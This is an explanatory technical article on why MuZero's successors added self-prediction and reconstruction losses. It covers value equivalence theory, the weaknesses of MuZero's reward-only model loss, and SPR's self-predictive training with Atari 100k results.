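# Why MuZero's successors added self-prediction and reconstruction losses

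## What does MuZero learn, and what may its model leave out?

MuZero is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced in 2019. It reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi and set a record on a suite of 57 Atari video games, without access to the rules of any of them. Before each move, it plans ahead using a world model, the part of an agent that predicts what follows from its actions. It learns this model from experience. DeepMind trained the model to predict only rewards, values and actions, not what the board or screen will look like a few moves later.

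Several other agents learn to predict more than MuZero does. EfficientZero, a direct descendant of MuZero, and SPR, an agent without a planner, also predict their own future internal states. Dreamer, a separate line of agents whose roots predate MuZero, reconstructs the images it receives. Each of these tasks adds a loss, which is an error that training tries to reduce. What such a loss could add depends on what MuZero's training already constrains and what it leaves free.

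### States, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a number called the reward. In Atari, the reward is the points scored. In Go, MuZero receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. Often the agent has no direct access to the state and receives only an observation, such as a screen image. A single image of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving.

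A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the sum of rewards the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$v_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the next move counts as 1, and the same reward one move later counts as 0.9. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest possible value.

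Model-free agents estimate values or good actions directly from experience. Model-based agents learn to predict the environment and use the predictions to choose actions or train a policy. Before MuZero, most learned models predicted either the true state or the observations. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) built SimPLe, an agent whose model predicts the game's next frame and the reward, and whose policy is trained inside the predicted game. Their models improved only after they switched off the training signal from pixels that the network already predicted well. They guessed that large areas of background had dominated the training at the expense of small things that decide the game, such as the ball in Pong.

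### Three functions and a search

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, started from AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier board-game program, which plans with a perfect simulator of the game. They replaced the simulator with neural networks that compute three functions:

- The representation function $h$ encodes the observations so far into a latent state, $s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$. The latent state is the vector of numbers on which the model operates.
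- The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state, $r^k,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k)$.
- The prediction function $f$ reads a policy and a value off a latent state, $\mathbf{p}^k,v^k=f(s^k)$.

The superscript counts imagined steps. For Atari, the representation function receives the last 32 frames (884,736 colour values) and the actions that led to them, and turns them into a latent state of 9,216 numbers. The model then runs on latent states alone until the agent makes a real move and receives a new observation.

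The planner is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined futures one node at a time. The root is $s^0$. Each simulation walks down from the root, and at every node it picks the action with the largest

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average return that earlier simulations found after this action, $P$ is the probability that the prediction function gives it, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ stays close to 1.25. The search therefore tries actions that have done well so far and actions that have a high $P$ but few visits. When a simulation leaves the existing tree, the dynamics function computes one new latent state and reward, the prediction function evaluates that state, and the search updates the averages along the path with the result. MuZero runs 50 simulations per search in Atari and 800 in board games. It then samples its real move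 according to how often the search visited each action at the root.

These visit counts also matter for training, because they usually make a better policy than the network's first guess. The weight on $P$ also keeps the search close to familiar actions, where *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found the model to be more accurate.

### The loss

To train the three functions, MuZero takes a stored stretch of play, encodes the observations up to time $t$, and runs the dynamics function forward for $K$ steps with the actions that the agent really took. Schrittwieser and colleagues used $K=5$. At each step they compared the model's outputs with what the record of play contains:

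$$l_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_{\text{reward}}(r_t^k,\,u_{t+k})+\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell_{\text{policy}}(\mathbf{p}_t^k,\,\pi_{t+k})+\ell_{\text{value}}(v_t^k,\,z_{t+k})\right]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term only keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small (its $c$ is unrelated to the one in the search rule). Each of the other three terms has its own target.

The reward prediction $r_t^k$ has to match $u_{t+k}$, the reward that the agent received. This term counts from $k=1$, since the model predicts no reward before the first action. The policy prediction $\mathbf{p}_t^k$ has to match $\pi_{t+k}$, the visit shares from the search at that moment of the game, so the network learns to reach in one pass what the search had to work out. The value prediction $v_t^k$ has to match $z_{t+k}$. In board games this is simply the final result. In Atari it is an n-step return, written here for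 time $t$:

$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n}+\gamma^n\nu_{t+n}$$

The value target adds $n$ observed rewards to $\nu_{t+n}$, the search's estimate of the value $n$ steps later. Training a value estimate on a target that itself contains a value estimate is called bootstrapping. With the paper's Atari settings of $n=10$ and $\gamma=0.997$, $\nu_{t+n}$ has a weight of 0.97, so in a long game most of the target can come from the agent's own estimate rather than from observed rewards.

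Nothing in this loss ties the latent state to the observation. The images from $t+1$ to $t+5$ are recorded, but the loss does not compare them, or any encoding of them, with the latent states that the dynamics function produces. The images affect training only indirectly, through the searches the agent ran when it first saw them.

Schrittwieser and colleagues deliberately did not require the latent state to reproduce the observation. This greatly reduces what the state must maintain and predict, and they wanted it "free to represent state in whatever way is relevant" to values and policies. They also objected to the usual practice of learning a representation, then a model, then a plan, because the agent cannot then shape its model for planning, and small modelling errors may compound as the plan gets longer. They argued that models that reconstruct pixels and models that predict future latent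 states both use most of their capacity on detail that may be irrelevant. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), DeepMind's announcement for general readers, gives the example that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of raindrops.

So the two kinds of loss that later agents adopted were on the table in 2019, and MuZero's designers had turned them down.

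### Value equivalence

How wrong can a model be and still serve for planning? Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the question an exact form. Their starting point is the Bellman update, the basic step of planning with values. It takes any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and replaces the number at $s$ with the expected next reward plus the discounted number at the next state:

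$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi,\,S'\sim p}\left[r(s,A)+\gamma v(S')\right]$$

The environment supplies the true rewards $r$ and transition probabilities $p$. A learned model has its own versions of both, and so gives its own update, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. Now fix two sets: $\Pi$, which holds policies, and $\mathcal{V}$, which holds functions. For these sets, the model is value equivalent to the environment if

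$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v=\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and all }v\in\mathcal{V}.$$

Whatever else the model gets wrong does not count.

For example, suppose a corridor has three cells, A, B and C. Entering C from B gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, all other moves give 0, and the discount is 0.9. A lamp on the wall alternates between red and green at every step and affects nothing else. Under the policy that always moves right, the value of B is 1 and the value of A is 0.9, regardless of the lamp's color.

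Suppose a model predicts the cells correctly but treats the lamp's color as a coin flip. For the move from A to B, the true update is $0+0.9\times 1=0.9$. The model averages over a red and a green version of B, both worth 1, so its update is also 0.9. For this policy and value function, the model is as good as the real corridor for computing updates.

The model gets the update wrong for a different function, one that is 1 if the lamp is green and 0 if it is red. If the lamp is red now, it will be green after the move, so the true update is $0+0.9\times 1=0.9$. The model gives green a probability of one half, so it returns 0.45. This error would matter if the reward were changed to favor green lamps.

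The same example shows why the set of admissible models shrinks as $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ grow. Suppose the model gives green a probability of $q$. The value function yields 0.9 for every $q$ between 0 and 1, so it admits all of these models. The lamp function yields $0.9q$, which is correct only at $q=1$. Each pair of a policy and a function gives the model another set of equations to satisfy, which can remove models from the admissible set but cannot add any.

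Grimm and colleagues also worked out how fast this goes. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and known rewards, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave a set of possible transition models whose dimension is at most

$$|\mathcal{S}|\left(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|-mk\right).$$

Because $m$ and $k$ are multiplied, each extra function constrains the model more when there are more policies to apply it to. Functions that are weighted sums of others in the set add no constraint. When $m$ reaches the number of actions and $k$ the number of states, the bound is zero and only the true transitions satisfy the constraints, so a model that has to work for every policy and every function must be a complete model of the environment.

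An agent with a small network can benefit from stopping well short of that point. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models fitted to predict the next state as well as possible, using two grid games and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and on the grid games their advantage was largest when the models were most restricted. These tasks are small, but the results support the reason MuZero's designers gave.

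### Proper value equivalence, and where MuZero stands

The 2020 definition leaves one awkward choice, namely which functions to put in $\mathcal{V}$. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed it. If one applies the Bellman update for a policy again and again, the result converges on that policy's value function from any starting point. So they required only that the model and the environment agree on the values themselves:

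$$\tilde{v}_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi.$$

This condition is much looser, and many different models can satisfy it even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. Grimm and colleagues proved that if part of the state has no effect on the values of the policies in $\Pi$, a model can give that part any dynamics and still satisfy the condition. They also proved that a model which satisfies it for all deterministic policies is good enough for optimal planning, because the best policy in the model is also a best policy in the environment.

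The model's errors can go beyond irrelevant visual details. In one experiment on a grid of four connected rooms, a model was drawn at random from those that satisfy the condition for all policies. The best policy was then followed through that model, and its path included diagonal steps, which the real grid forbids. The model had the grid's geometry wrong, but its errors cancelled out in the values.

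A policy can depend on the lamp even if the reward does not. Suppose the agent may also stand still, and consider the policy "move only while the lamp is green". In the real environment, an agent starting in A on red needs four steps to collect its reward, so the policy's value is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. In the coin-flip model, its value is about 0.67. The model is therefore not properly value equivalent for this policy, though it is for policies that ignore the lamp. Planning does not suffer, since always moving right is the best policy in both the environment and the model. Proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies is sufficient for optimal planning, but it is not necessary in this corridor.

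In 2020 the group conjectured that MuZero outperformed similar agents because its training covers many policies and many functions. The 2021 derivation supports a weaker claim. For a simplified version of the loss, and under a smoothness assumption, a low MuZero loss implies a low proper-value-equivalence error for one policy, the one that collected the data. The theorem about optimal planning requires proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies. Adding a loss on the value functions of stored past policies raised the median Atari score slightly.

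Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, showed that losses of MuZero's type, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function. They also found that a deterministic model can be enough for accurate values, although a stochastic model with a corrected loss still has advantages. MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it cannot choose the lamp's colour at random. It could instead leave out the lamp by giving red and green corridors the same latent state.

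MuZero's loss gives the network no reason to keep the lamp's colour, but a trained network may well still encode it in some of its 9,216 numbers, by accident or because it helped early in training.

### Three kinds of target

The alternatives differ in what they add to the reward-based targets. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) sorts representations this way. An encoder trained only through a value function has to keep the information that matters for values. A self-predictive encoder has to produce latent states that, together with the action, can predict the next latent state without more information from the past. An observation-predictive encoder has to produce latent states that can predict observations.

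EfficientZero adds a self-prediction loss. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this loss as the squared difference between the latent state that the model predicts and the one that the encoder computes from the next real observation. According to *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Dreamer's world model instead learns its latent states by reconstructing observations, and also predicts the reward and whether the episode continues.

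| Training | What the model has to predict | Agents | Does the loss require the lamp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-only | Rewards, values and the search policy | MuZero | No |
| Self-predictive | The agent's own encoding of future observations, alongside reward-based targets | SPR, EfficientZero | Only if the encoder already registers it |
| Reconstructive | The observation itself, along with reward and continuation | Dreamer | Yes, if it is visible |

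The last column describes what a perfect score on each loss would require. In practice, a lamp of a few pixels adds very little to the reconstruction error, which is the same problem as with the ball in Pong.

### Atari 100k and the human-normalised score

Much of the evidence about these losses comes from one benchmark, Atari 100k, which tests how well an agent learns from far less play than the original MuZero had. MuZero set its record on the 57 Atari games using 20 billion frames of play per game. A variant, MuZero Reanalyze, used 200 million by re-running the search on old games to get fresh targets. Atari 100k uses the limit that Kaiser and colleagues proposed for SimPLe, 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. The agent repeats every action for four frames, so this comes to 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play, and MuZero's record run had 50,000 times as much.

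The benchmark thus tests sample efficiency, which is how well an agent performs after a given amount of experience. The two hours also allow a rough comparison with people, because the human testers who supplied the reference scores had about the same time to learn each game, according to *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021). By contrast, the conventional Atari budget of 50 million steps is about 39 days of play, according to *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024).

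Raw points mean different things in different games, so researchers rescale them:

$$\text{human-normalised score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

A human-normalized score is 0 for random play and 1, or 100%, for the human reference. For Breakout, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard reference values as 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the human. SimPLe's 16.4 points normalize to $(16.4-1.7)/(30.5-1.7)$, or about 0.51. MuZero's 864 points, after 20 billion frames, normalize to about 30.

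An agent's overall score depends a good deal on how its scores in individual games are combined. *NASDAQ* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, lists 82 points in Boxing and 3,238 in Private Eye for DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. Normalised so that random play is 0 and human level is 1, these scores are 6.8 and less than 0.05. Boxing alone therefore adds 0.26 to the mean over 26 games, as much as going from random play to human level in nearly seven games. The median avoids this problem, but progress on the hardest games does not change it. Many papers now also report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores.

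The human reference score is well below the best human play. It comes from professional game testers after about two hours of practice, whereas *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) reports that human world records have a median normalised score of 4,400%.

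## Where does training on rewards, values and policies alone fall short?

The version of MuZero that set the Atari record trained on 50,000 times as much play as Atari 100k allows. Four weaknesses of its loss could help explain why it needed so much. First, rewards carry little information. Second, the value targets rest partly on the agent's own value estimates. Third, the loss doesn't train a predicted latent state to match the encoding of the screen that actually followed. Fourth, the model learns only from the actions the agent took. The evidence for these weaknesses is uneven, and some of it comes from agents that differ from MuZero in important ways.

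### Few numbers, many of them zero

For each stored position, MuZero's loss trains the network to match only five rewards, six values and six search policies. A single 96 × 96 colour screen holds 27,648 numbers, and the loss uses none of them as a target. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil et al., 2021) describes the whole training signal as scalar reward, because the value and policy targets also derive from rewards. This slightly understates the signal, since a search policy in Go gives a probability for each of 362 possible moves. But the search can rank moves only by the rewards and values that the network predicts, so the policy target adds no information if those predictions carry none.

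The corridor from the previous section shows the extreme case. Until the agent first enters cell C, every reward it receives is 0. A network that gives all the cells the same latent state and always predicts a reward and value of 0 fits these targets perfectly. The search then finds no difference between the actions, so its visit counts roughly repeat the network's existing policy. As a result, no part of the loss trains the network to distinguish A from B.

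In 2021, Grimm and colleagues ran their own implementation of MuZero for 500 million frames per Atari game. It scored exactly 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Freeway, where points are hard to get. These zeros could reflect this shortfall in training, but they could also come from poor exploration. An agent cannot learn from a reward it never finds, and predicting the screen would not by itself lead the agent to the reward. Separating the two explanations would require changing how often rewards arrive while keeping the rest of the game fixed, which this experiment did not do.

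A result from Mountain Car points the other way. In this task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and reach the hilltop, its only goal. De Vries and colleagues gave MuZero a latent state of four numbers. After training, the latent states largely preserved the car's position and velocity, although neither was in any training target. The network had stretched the latent space so that states with similar values lay close together. So a sparse signal can be enough to recover the full state, at least where the state consists of two numbers and both matter for reaching the goal.

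### Targets built on guesses and chance

A bootstrapped value target can be inaccurate because the observed rewards come from a single stretch of play, which might have gone differently, and because the value estimate added at the end is only as accurate as the current network's predictions.

An experiment by Schrittwieser and colleagues on Ms. Pac-Man comes closest to testing how much noisy training targets hurt learning. They replaced MuZero's objective with that of Q-learning, a model-free method that bootstraps from the network's own estimates of each action's value, and removed the search. The resulting agent learned much more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They conjectured that MuZero's search gives a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's biased, noisy targets. The experiment changed the loss, the network's outputs and the search all at once, so it doesn't isolate the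 effect of the noise, and if anything the result favours MuZero.

The case is firmer when the environment itself involves chance. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *λ-models*, proved that MuZero's value loss then has its minimum in the wrong place, even if the model is perfect. For one predicted step, the loss is

$$\left(\hat v(\hat x_1)-\left[r(x_1)+\gamma v'(x_2)\right]\right)^2$$

Here $\hat x_1$ is a next state drawn from the model, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the states that actually followed, $\hat v$ is the value function being trained, and $v'$ is the estimate used for bootstrapping. The problem is that $\hat x_1$ and $x_1$ can differ.

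Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to a room worth 1 or a room worth 0. A perfect model tosses its own coin, so its room matches the one in the recorded game only half the time. Whichever room the model reaches, the average target is 0.5. Predicting the correct values of 1 and 0 gives a mean squared error of 0.5, while predicting 0.5 for both rooms gives 0.25. Training therefore pushes both predictions towards 0.5, however much data is used.

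The proof assumes a model that draws its next state at random, but MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic. MuZero's full loss also includes a value term for the encoded state, before the model predicts any steps, and that term compares each room's predicted value with that room's own return. So the proof shows that the loss on predicted steps is biased, but not how large the bias is in MuZero itself.

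Voelcker and colleagues measured the effect in two settings, comparing MuZero's loss with a related one called IterVAML. IterVAML matches the value of the predicted state to the value of the observed next state, and trains the value function separately on targets from the model.

- In random problems with 50 states, each state led to one main successor with probability 0.75 and otherwise to one of nine others. With an unrestricted model, the average value error was about 2.5 for MuZero's scheme and 0.003 for IterVAML. In the deterministic version, both errors were at or below 0.005.
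- In a harder test, a simulated humanoid had to run while random noise disturbed its actions. A little noise did no harm. At the highest level, the agent with MuZero's loss fell to the level of a baseline without any value-based model loss, while the IterVAML agent lost less.

On the small problems, the fault lies in how MuZero learns values. When Voelcker and colleagues kept MuZero's way of training the model but learned the values from the model's own predictions, the gap to IterVAML almost disappeared. Most of the common benchmarks are deterministic, so this bias probably explains little of MuZero's need for data on them.

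The same paper does not settle whether a loss of MuZero's type needs a self-prediction loss beside it. All the agents in its main experiments had a self-prediction loss, which trained the model to predict the encoding of the next observation. In an appendix, Voelcker and colleagues call this addition necessary for good performance with any of the losses, but their ablation supports a weaker claim. When they removed both the latent space and the added loss, all eight IterVAML runs broke down before 100,000 steps. Runs with MuZero's loss did not break down, and with a model that worked directly on observations, they did better without the addition. Neither result shows how a MuZero agent would perform if it kept its latent space and lost only the self-prediction loss.

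The added loss also creates a problem when transitions are random. If an action can lead to either of two rooms, a deterministic model minimises its squared error by predicting the average of the rooms' latent states, and the value network may not assign that average state the average of the two rooms' values.

### Predicted states that drift away

After training MuZero on Mountain Car, de Vries and colleagues traced a successful run through the latent space in two ways. First, they encoded every observation along the run. Second, they encoded only the first observation and used the dynamics function to predict the later latent states from the actions taken. Although both paths represented the same run, the predicted one passed through a completely different region of the latent space. They saw this repeatedly across different experiments.

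Value equivalence allows the encoding of cell B and the prediction of cell B to be two unrelated vectors, as long as the prediction function outputs a value of 1 for both. But the network may then have to learn the value of B twice, and what it learns from one vector need not carry over to the other. De Vries and colleagues wrote that this divergence could waste generalisation and make planning unstable, though the picture of the two paths measures neither effect. They proposed penalising the distance between predicted and encoded states, much like the consistency loss that EfficientZero later used, or adding a decoder that recovers the observation.

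*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) examines how drift affects play in MuZero models trained for 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. The models included decoders that turn latent states back into boards or screens, but these had no consistent effect on playing strength. The three Atari models also had a consistency loss, so plain MuZero agents may well drift further.

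The decoded boards stayed accurate for a few steps and then blurred. In the Atari games, small moving objects were decoded least accurately, and the images got much worse beyond the five steps the model was trained on. The predicted values deteriorated less. Search trees in Gomoku often continue past the end of the game into impossible positions, where the decoded boards are badly blurred, but the predicted values still matched the outcome up to about ten steps past the end.

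Tree search also gives some protection, because it chooses moves using averages over many predicted states. In Go, these averages had much smaller errors than single predictions, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within bounds.

Guei and colleagues then varied the number of simulations in each search. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors from long predictions had built up. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the original MuZero's gains from search in Atari levelled off at around 100 simulations. So scores drop only in searches far larger than the agent normally runs.

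### A model that knows its own habits

Jinke He and colleagues tested how reliable MuZero's model is on play that differs from the play it was trained on. They used three deterministic environments: Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a version of Lunar Lander, in which it lands a small spacecraft, and Breakout. Using different random seeds, they trained 30 agents for 100,000 steps each in Cart Pole, 30 for 1 million steps each in Lunar Lander, and 20 for 500,000 steps each in Breakout.

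Starting from a real state, they fed the same $h$ actions to the environment and to the model, and compared the discounted rewards:

$$\left|\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}u_{t+k}-\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}r_t^k\right|$$

The rewards $u$ come from the environment and the rewards $r$ from the model. For a whole policy, the error is the difference between the two sums after each is averaged over the action sequences that the policy would choose. The measure leaves out the value network, so it tests the model alone.

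The error for the agent's own current policy was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested. That horizon was the same length as in training, ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had gathered its data.

In all three environments, the error was larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. He et al. tested this by ranking every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The pattern seemed to grow stronger as training went on, perhaps because the agents' choices became more predictable.

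They also saved each agent's model at several points in training and used it to evaluate the policies the agent had at other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy the agent had when the model was saved. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about later policies. This is the most damaging result for planning, since a search cannot find a better policy if the model does not predict a higher value for it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

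To see how much harm this does, He and colleagues ran the search without the value network and estimated the value of new positions by playing random moves inside the model. They did this both with the policy network's usual guidance, which they call the policy prior, and with all actions weighted equally.

| Environment | Search in the learned model, all actions weighted equally | Search in the learned model, guided by the policy network |
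|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some degree, far below the same search with the true environment | Beats the policy network alone, but gains much less than with the true environment |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Beats the policy network alone, but gains much less than with the true environment |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations, but does not beat the policy network alone |

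Planning still helped these agents despite the failures. With the value network back in place, MuZero played substantially better with search than with the policy network alone throughout training in all three environments. He and colleagues point out that part of that gain may come from the value network rather than from the model. They suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the network a better representation of values and policies.

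The policy prior limits the effect of the model's errors on MuZero's search. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, a search guided by the prior stayed closer to the actions that the network rated as most probable than an unguided search did, and the model's value errors along the simulated paths were smaller. AlphaZero's simulator makes no errors, so its prior mainly reduces computation. In MuZero, the prior may also steer the search away from a better plan.

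These experiments do not compare MuZero's loss with any other. He and colleagues expect models trained with reconstruction or consistency losses to generalise better when data is scarce, because these losses give the model more to learn from, but they did not test this. A model that reconstructs screens is also trained only on the screens its agent reached. Any learned model might be less accurate on unfamiliar behaviour, and it is still unknown whether a richer loss would reduce this problem.

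### Repairs that need no new kind of target

MuZero's loss covers only a single policy, and Grimm and colleagues tried to extend it to the values of past policies. At regular intervals, the agent stores a copy of the small networks that predict a policy and a value from the latent state, keeping up to 128 copies. An extra loss trains the predicted latent states to yield correct values for these old policies. Since the rewards come from the current policy's play, the method reweights them to estimate what an old policy would have received.

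They compared the modified agent with their unmodified MuZero on 57 Atari games, using three random seeds per game. The modified agent's average score was higher in 32 games, lower in 21 and the same in four. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the two agents game by game, gave $p = 0.044$ in favour of the modified agent, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Some scores changed a lot. Road Runner rose from about 152,000 points to 572,000, while Robotank fell from 53 to 25. Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Freeway stayed at 0, as expected, because old policies that never scored can't help the agent score. The improvement is modest and rests on few runs.

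Another repair uses imagined play. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, started from the fact that the true model and the true values always agree with each other, in that the Bellman update leaves the true values unchanged. They required the same of the learned model and values along imagined paths, with the loss

$$\sum_k\left(\operatorname{sg}\left[r^{k+1}+\gamma v^{k+1}\right]-v^k\right)^2$$

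Here sg stands for stop-gradient, which keeps the training signal from passing back through the bracket. The bracket is therefore a fixed target, and only $v^k$ moves towards it. Suppose the model of the corridor predicts a reward of 1 for entering C from B but gives B a value of 0.4. The loss then raises the value of B towards 1. If the model reached B through its own predictions, the correction also passes through the dynamics function and can change the latent state it produces.

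Farquhar and colleagues added this to Muesli, an agent with a MuZero-style model that looks one step ahead during training instead of building a search tree. In tests on five Atari games and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the agent learned faster in all but one environment. The median score across all 57 Atari games rose modestly, and the modified agent also beat its baseline in 9 × 9 Go. Results were considerably worse when the imagined paths repeated the actions the agent had actually taken than when they used newly sampled actions. This fits He and colleagues' findings, since newly sampled actions train the model beyond the recorded play.

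The agent did badly without the stop-gradient in the loss. Farquhar and colleagues suspected that the model had moved towards trivial solutions, such as predicting zero for every reward and value, which is perfectly self-consistent. They also tried the older Dyna method, which holds the model fixed and trains only the value function on imagined experience. It worked in small tabular problems but consistently made the agent worse in the larger environments. They contrast this with earlier success on Atari using models fitted to observations. The contrast suggests that value-equivalent models are less suitable for training on imagined experience, though the agents differ in too many other respects to prove it.

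Self-consistency targets come from the model itself. Training on them can extend what the model has learned to states and actions that the agent did not record, but it adds no new information about the environment.

### Hungry for data, but is it unstable?

MuZero is sample-inefficient. It trained on 20 billion frames per Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames per second, and reached a median score of 2,041% of the human reference. For each board game, it trained on 1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or about 2 billion positions counting repeats.

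Some of MuZero's need for data came from making too little use of old games rather than from its loss. MuZero Reanalyze still trained on rewards, values and search policies, but it reached a median score of 731% with 200 million frames, a hundredth of the data the original used. The best model-free agent in the same comparison reached 431% with the same 200 million frames, so this kind of training was efficient by the standards of its time. The EfficientZero paper attributes much of the remaining weakness at two hours of play to the lack of direct supervision for the model, and its ablations test that idea.

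There is little evidence that training on rewards, values and policies alone is unstable. Drift between predicted and encoded states is well established, but it counts as instability only if training breaks down or play gets worse. Play did get worse in two Atari games when searches used thousands of simulations. In experiments by Voelcker and colleagues, the training runs that broke down used IterVAML, a different loss from MuZero's. The closest case for MuZero's loss comes from the deterministic version of their 50-state problems, where the average error jumped to 36 at one model size but stayed below 0.4 at the next smaller and next larger sizes. They attribute such outliers to training that settles in poor solutions.

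With abundant data, however, MuZero reached superhuman play. In Go, its search performed about as well as one that used a perfect simulator, even with ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as the searches used in training.

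## How does an agent learn by predicting its own future representations?

*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020) introduced SPR, an agent that learns from the later screens that MuZero records but leaves out of its loss. SPR encodes these screens and learns to predict the encodings from the current screen and the actions taken. It can therefore learn from every recorded step, even if the reward is zero.

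SPR is model-free because it never plans with the dynamics function it learns. It builds on Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. When SPR plays, it encodes the screen and picks the action with the highest estimated value. It uses the dynamics function only during training, where the function changes what the encoder learns.

### One training step

SPR draws a short stretch of past play from memory and processes it as follows:

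1. The online encoder, which the agent also uses to play, turns the current observation (four stacked screens) into a latent state $z_t$ of 3,136 numbers.
2. The dynamics function takes $z_t$ and the action the agent really took, and predicts the next latent state. It then runs on its own output until it has predicted five steps, $\hat z_{t+1},\dots,\hat z_{t+5}$.
3. A target encoder encodes the five observations that really followed. It has the same structure as the online encoder, but the loss does not train it directly. Its weights are a moving average of the online encoder's weights, $\theta_{\text{target}}\leftarrow\tau\,\theta_{\text{target}}+(1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{online}}$.
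4. Projection heads compress the predicted and the target latent states into shorter vectors. A prediction head, which is a single linear layer, then transforms the predicted vectors only. The results are $\hat y_{t+k}$ for the predictions and $\tilde y_{t+k}$ for the targets.
5. The loss measures how well each pair of vectors lines up:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPR}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{\hat y_{t+k}\cdot\tilde y_{t+k}}{\lVert\hat y_{t+k}\rVert\,\lVert\tilde y_{t+k}\rVert}$$

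Each term of the sum is a cosine, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The agent minimises the Q-learning loss plus $2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPR}}$, and both losses train the online encoder.

With $\tau=0.99$, the target encoder moves a hundredth of the way towards the online encoder at each update. But SPR got its best scores with $\tau=0$, which removes the moving average and uses the current online encoder, behind a stop-gradient, as the target encoder.

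In those runs, SPR also augmented the data by shifting each observation by up to four pixels and varying its brightness, independently for every time step. The prediction therefore had to match the encoding of a slightly altered image, which trained the encoder to ignore such changes.

### What the loss added on Atari 100k

SPR reached a mean human-normalised score of 0.704 and a median of 0.415, averaged over ten runs per game. It beat the human reference in seven of the 26 games. Its median was 55% higher than the previous best of 0.268, from DrQ, a Q-learning agent that also trains on augmented screens. Because the two agents differ in more than the self-prediction loss, Schwarzer and colleagues also trained Rainbow with SPR's settings and augmentation but without that loss. SPR's mean was 47% higher than this control's, and its median was 20% higher.

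| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow control, no augmentation | 0.240 | 0.204 |
| SPR, no augmentation | 0.463 | 0.307 |
| Rainbow control, with augmentation | 0.480 | 0.346 |
| **SPR, with augmentation** | **0.704** | **0.415** |
| Predicts one step instead of five | 0.570 | 0.301 |
| No dynamics, matches two views of the same screen | 0.507 | 0.271 |
| No projection or prediction heads | 0.437 | 0.171 |
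| No stop-gradient on the targets | 0.515 | 0.278 |
| Squared error without normalisation | 0.047 | 0.040 |

The last five rows are ablations of SPR with augmentation. Self-prediction raised the mean by about 0.22 both with and without augmentation, so it did more than help the agent learn from augmented screens.

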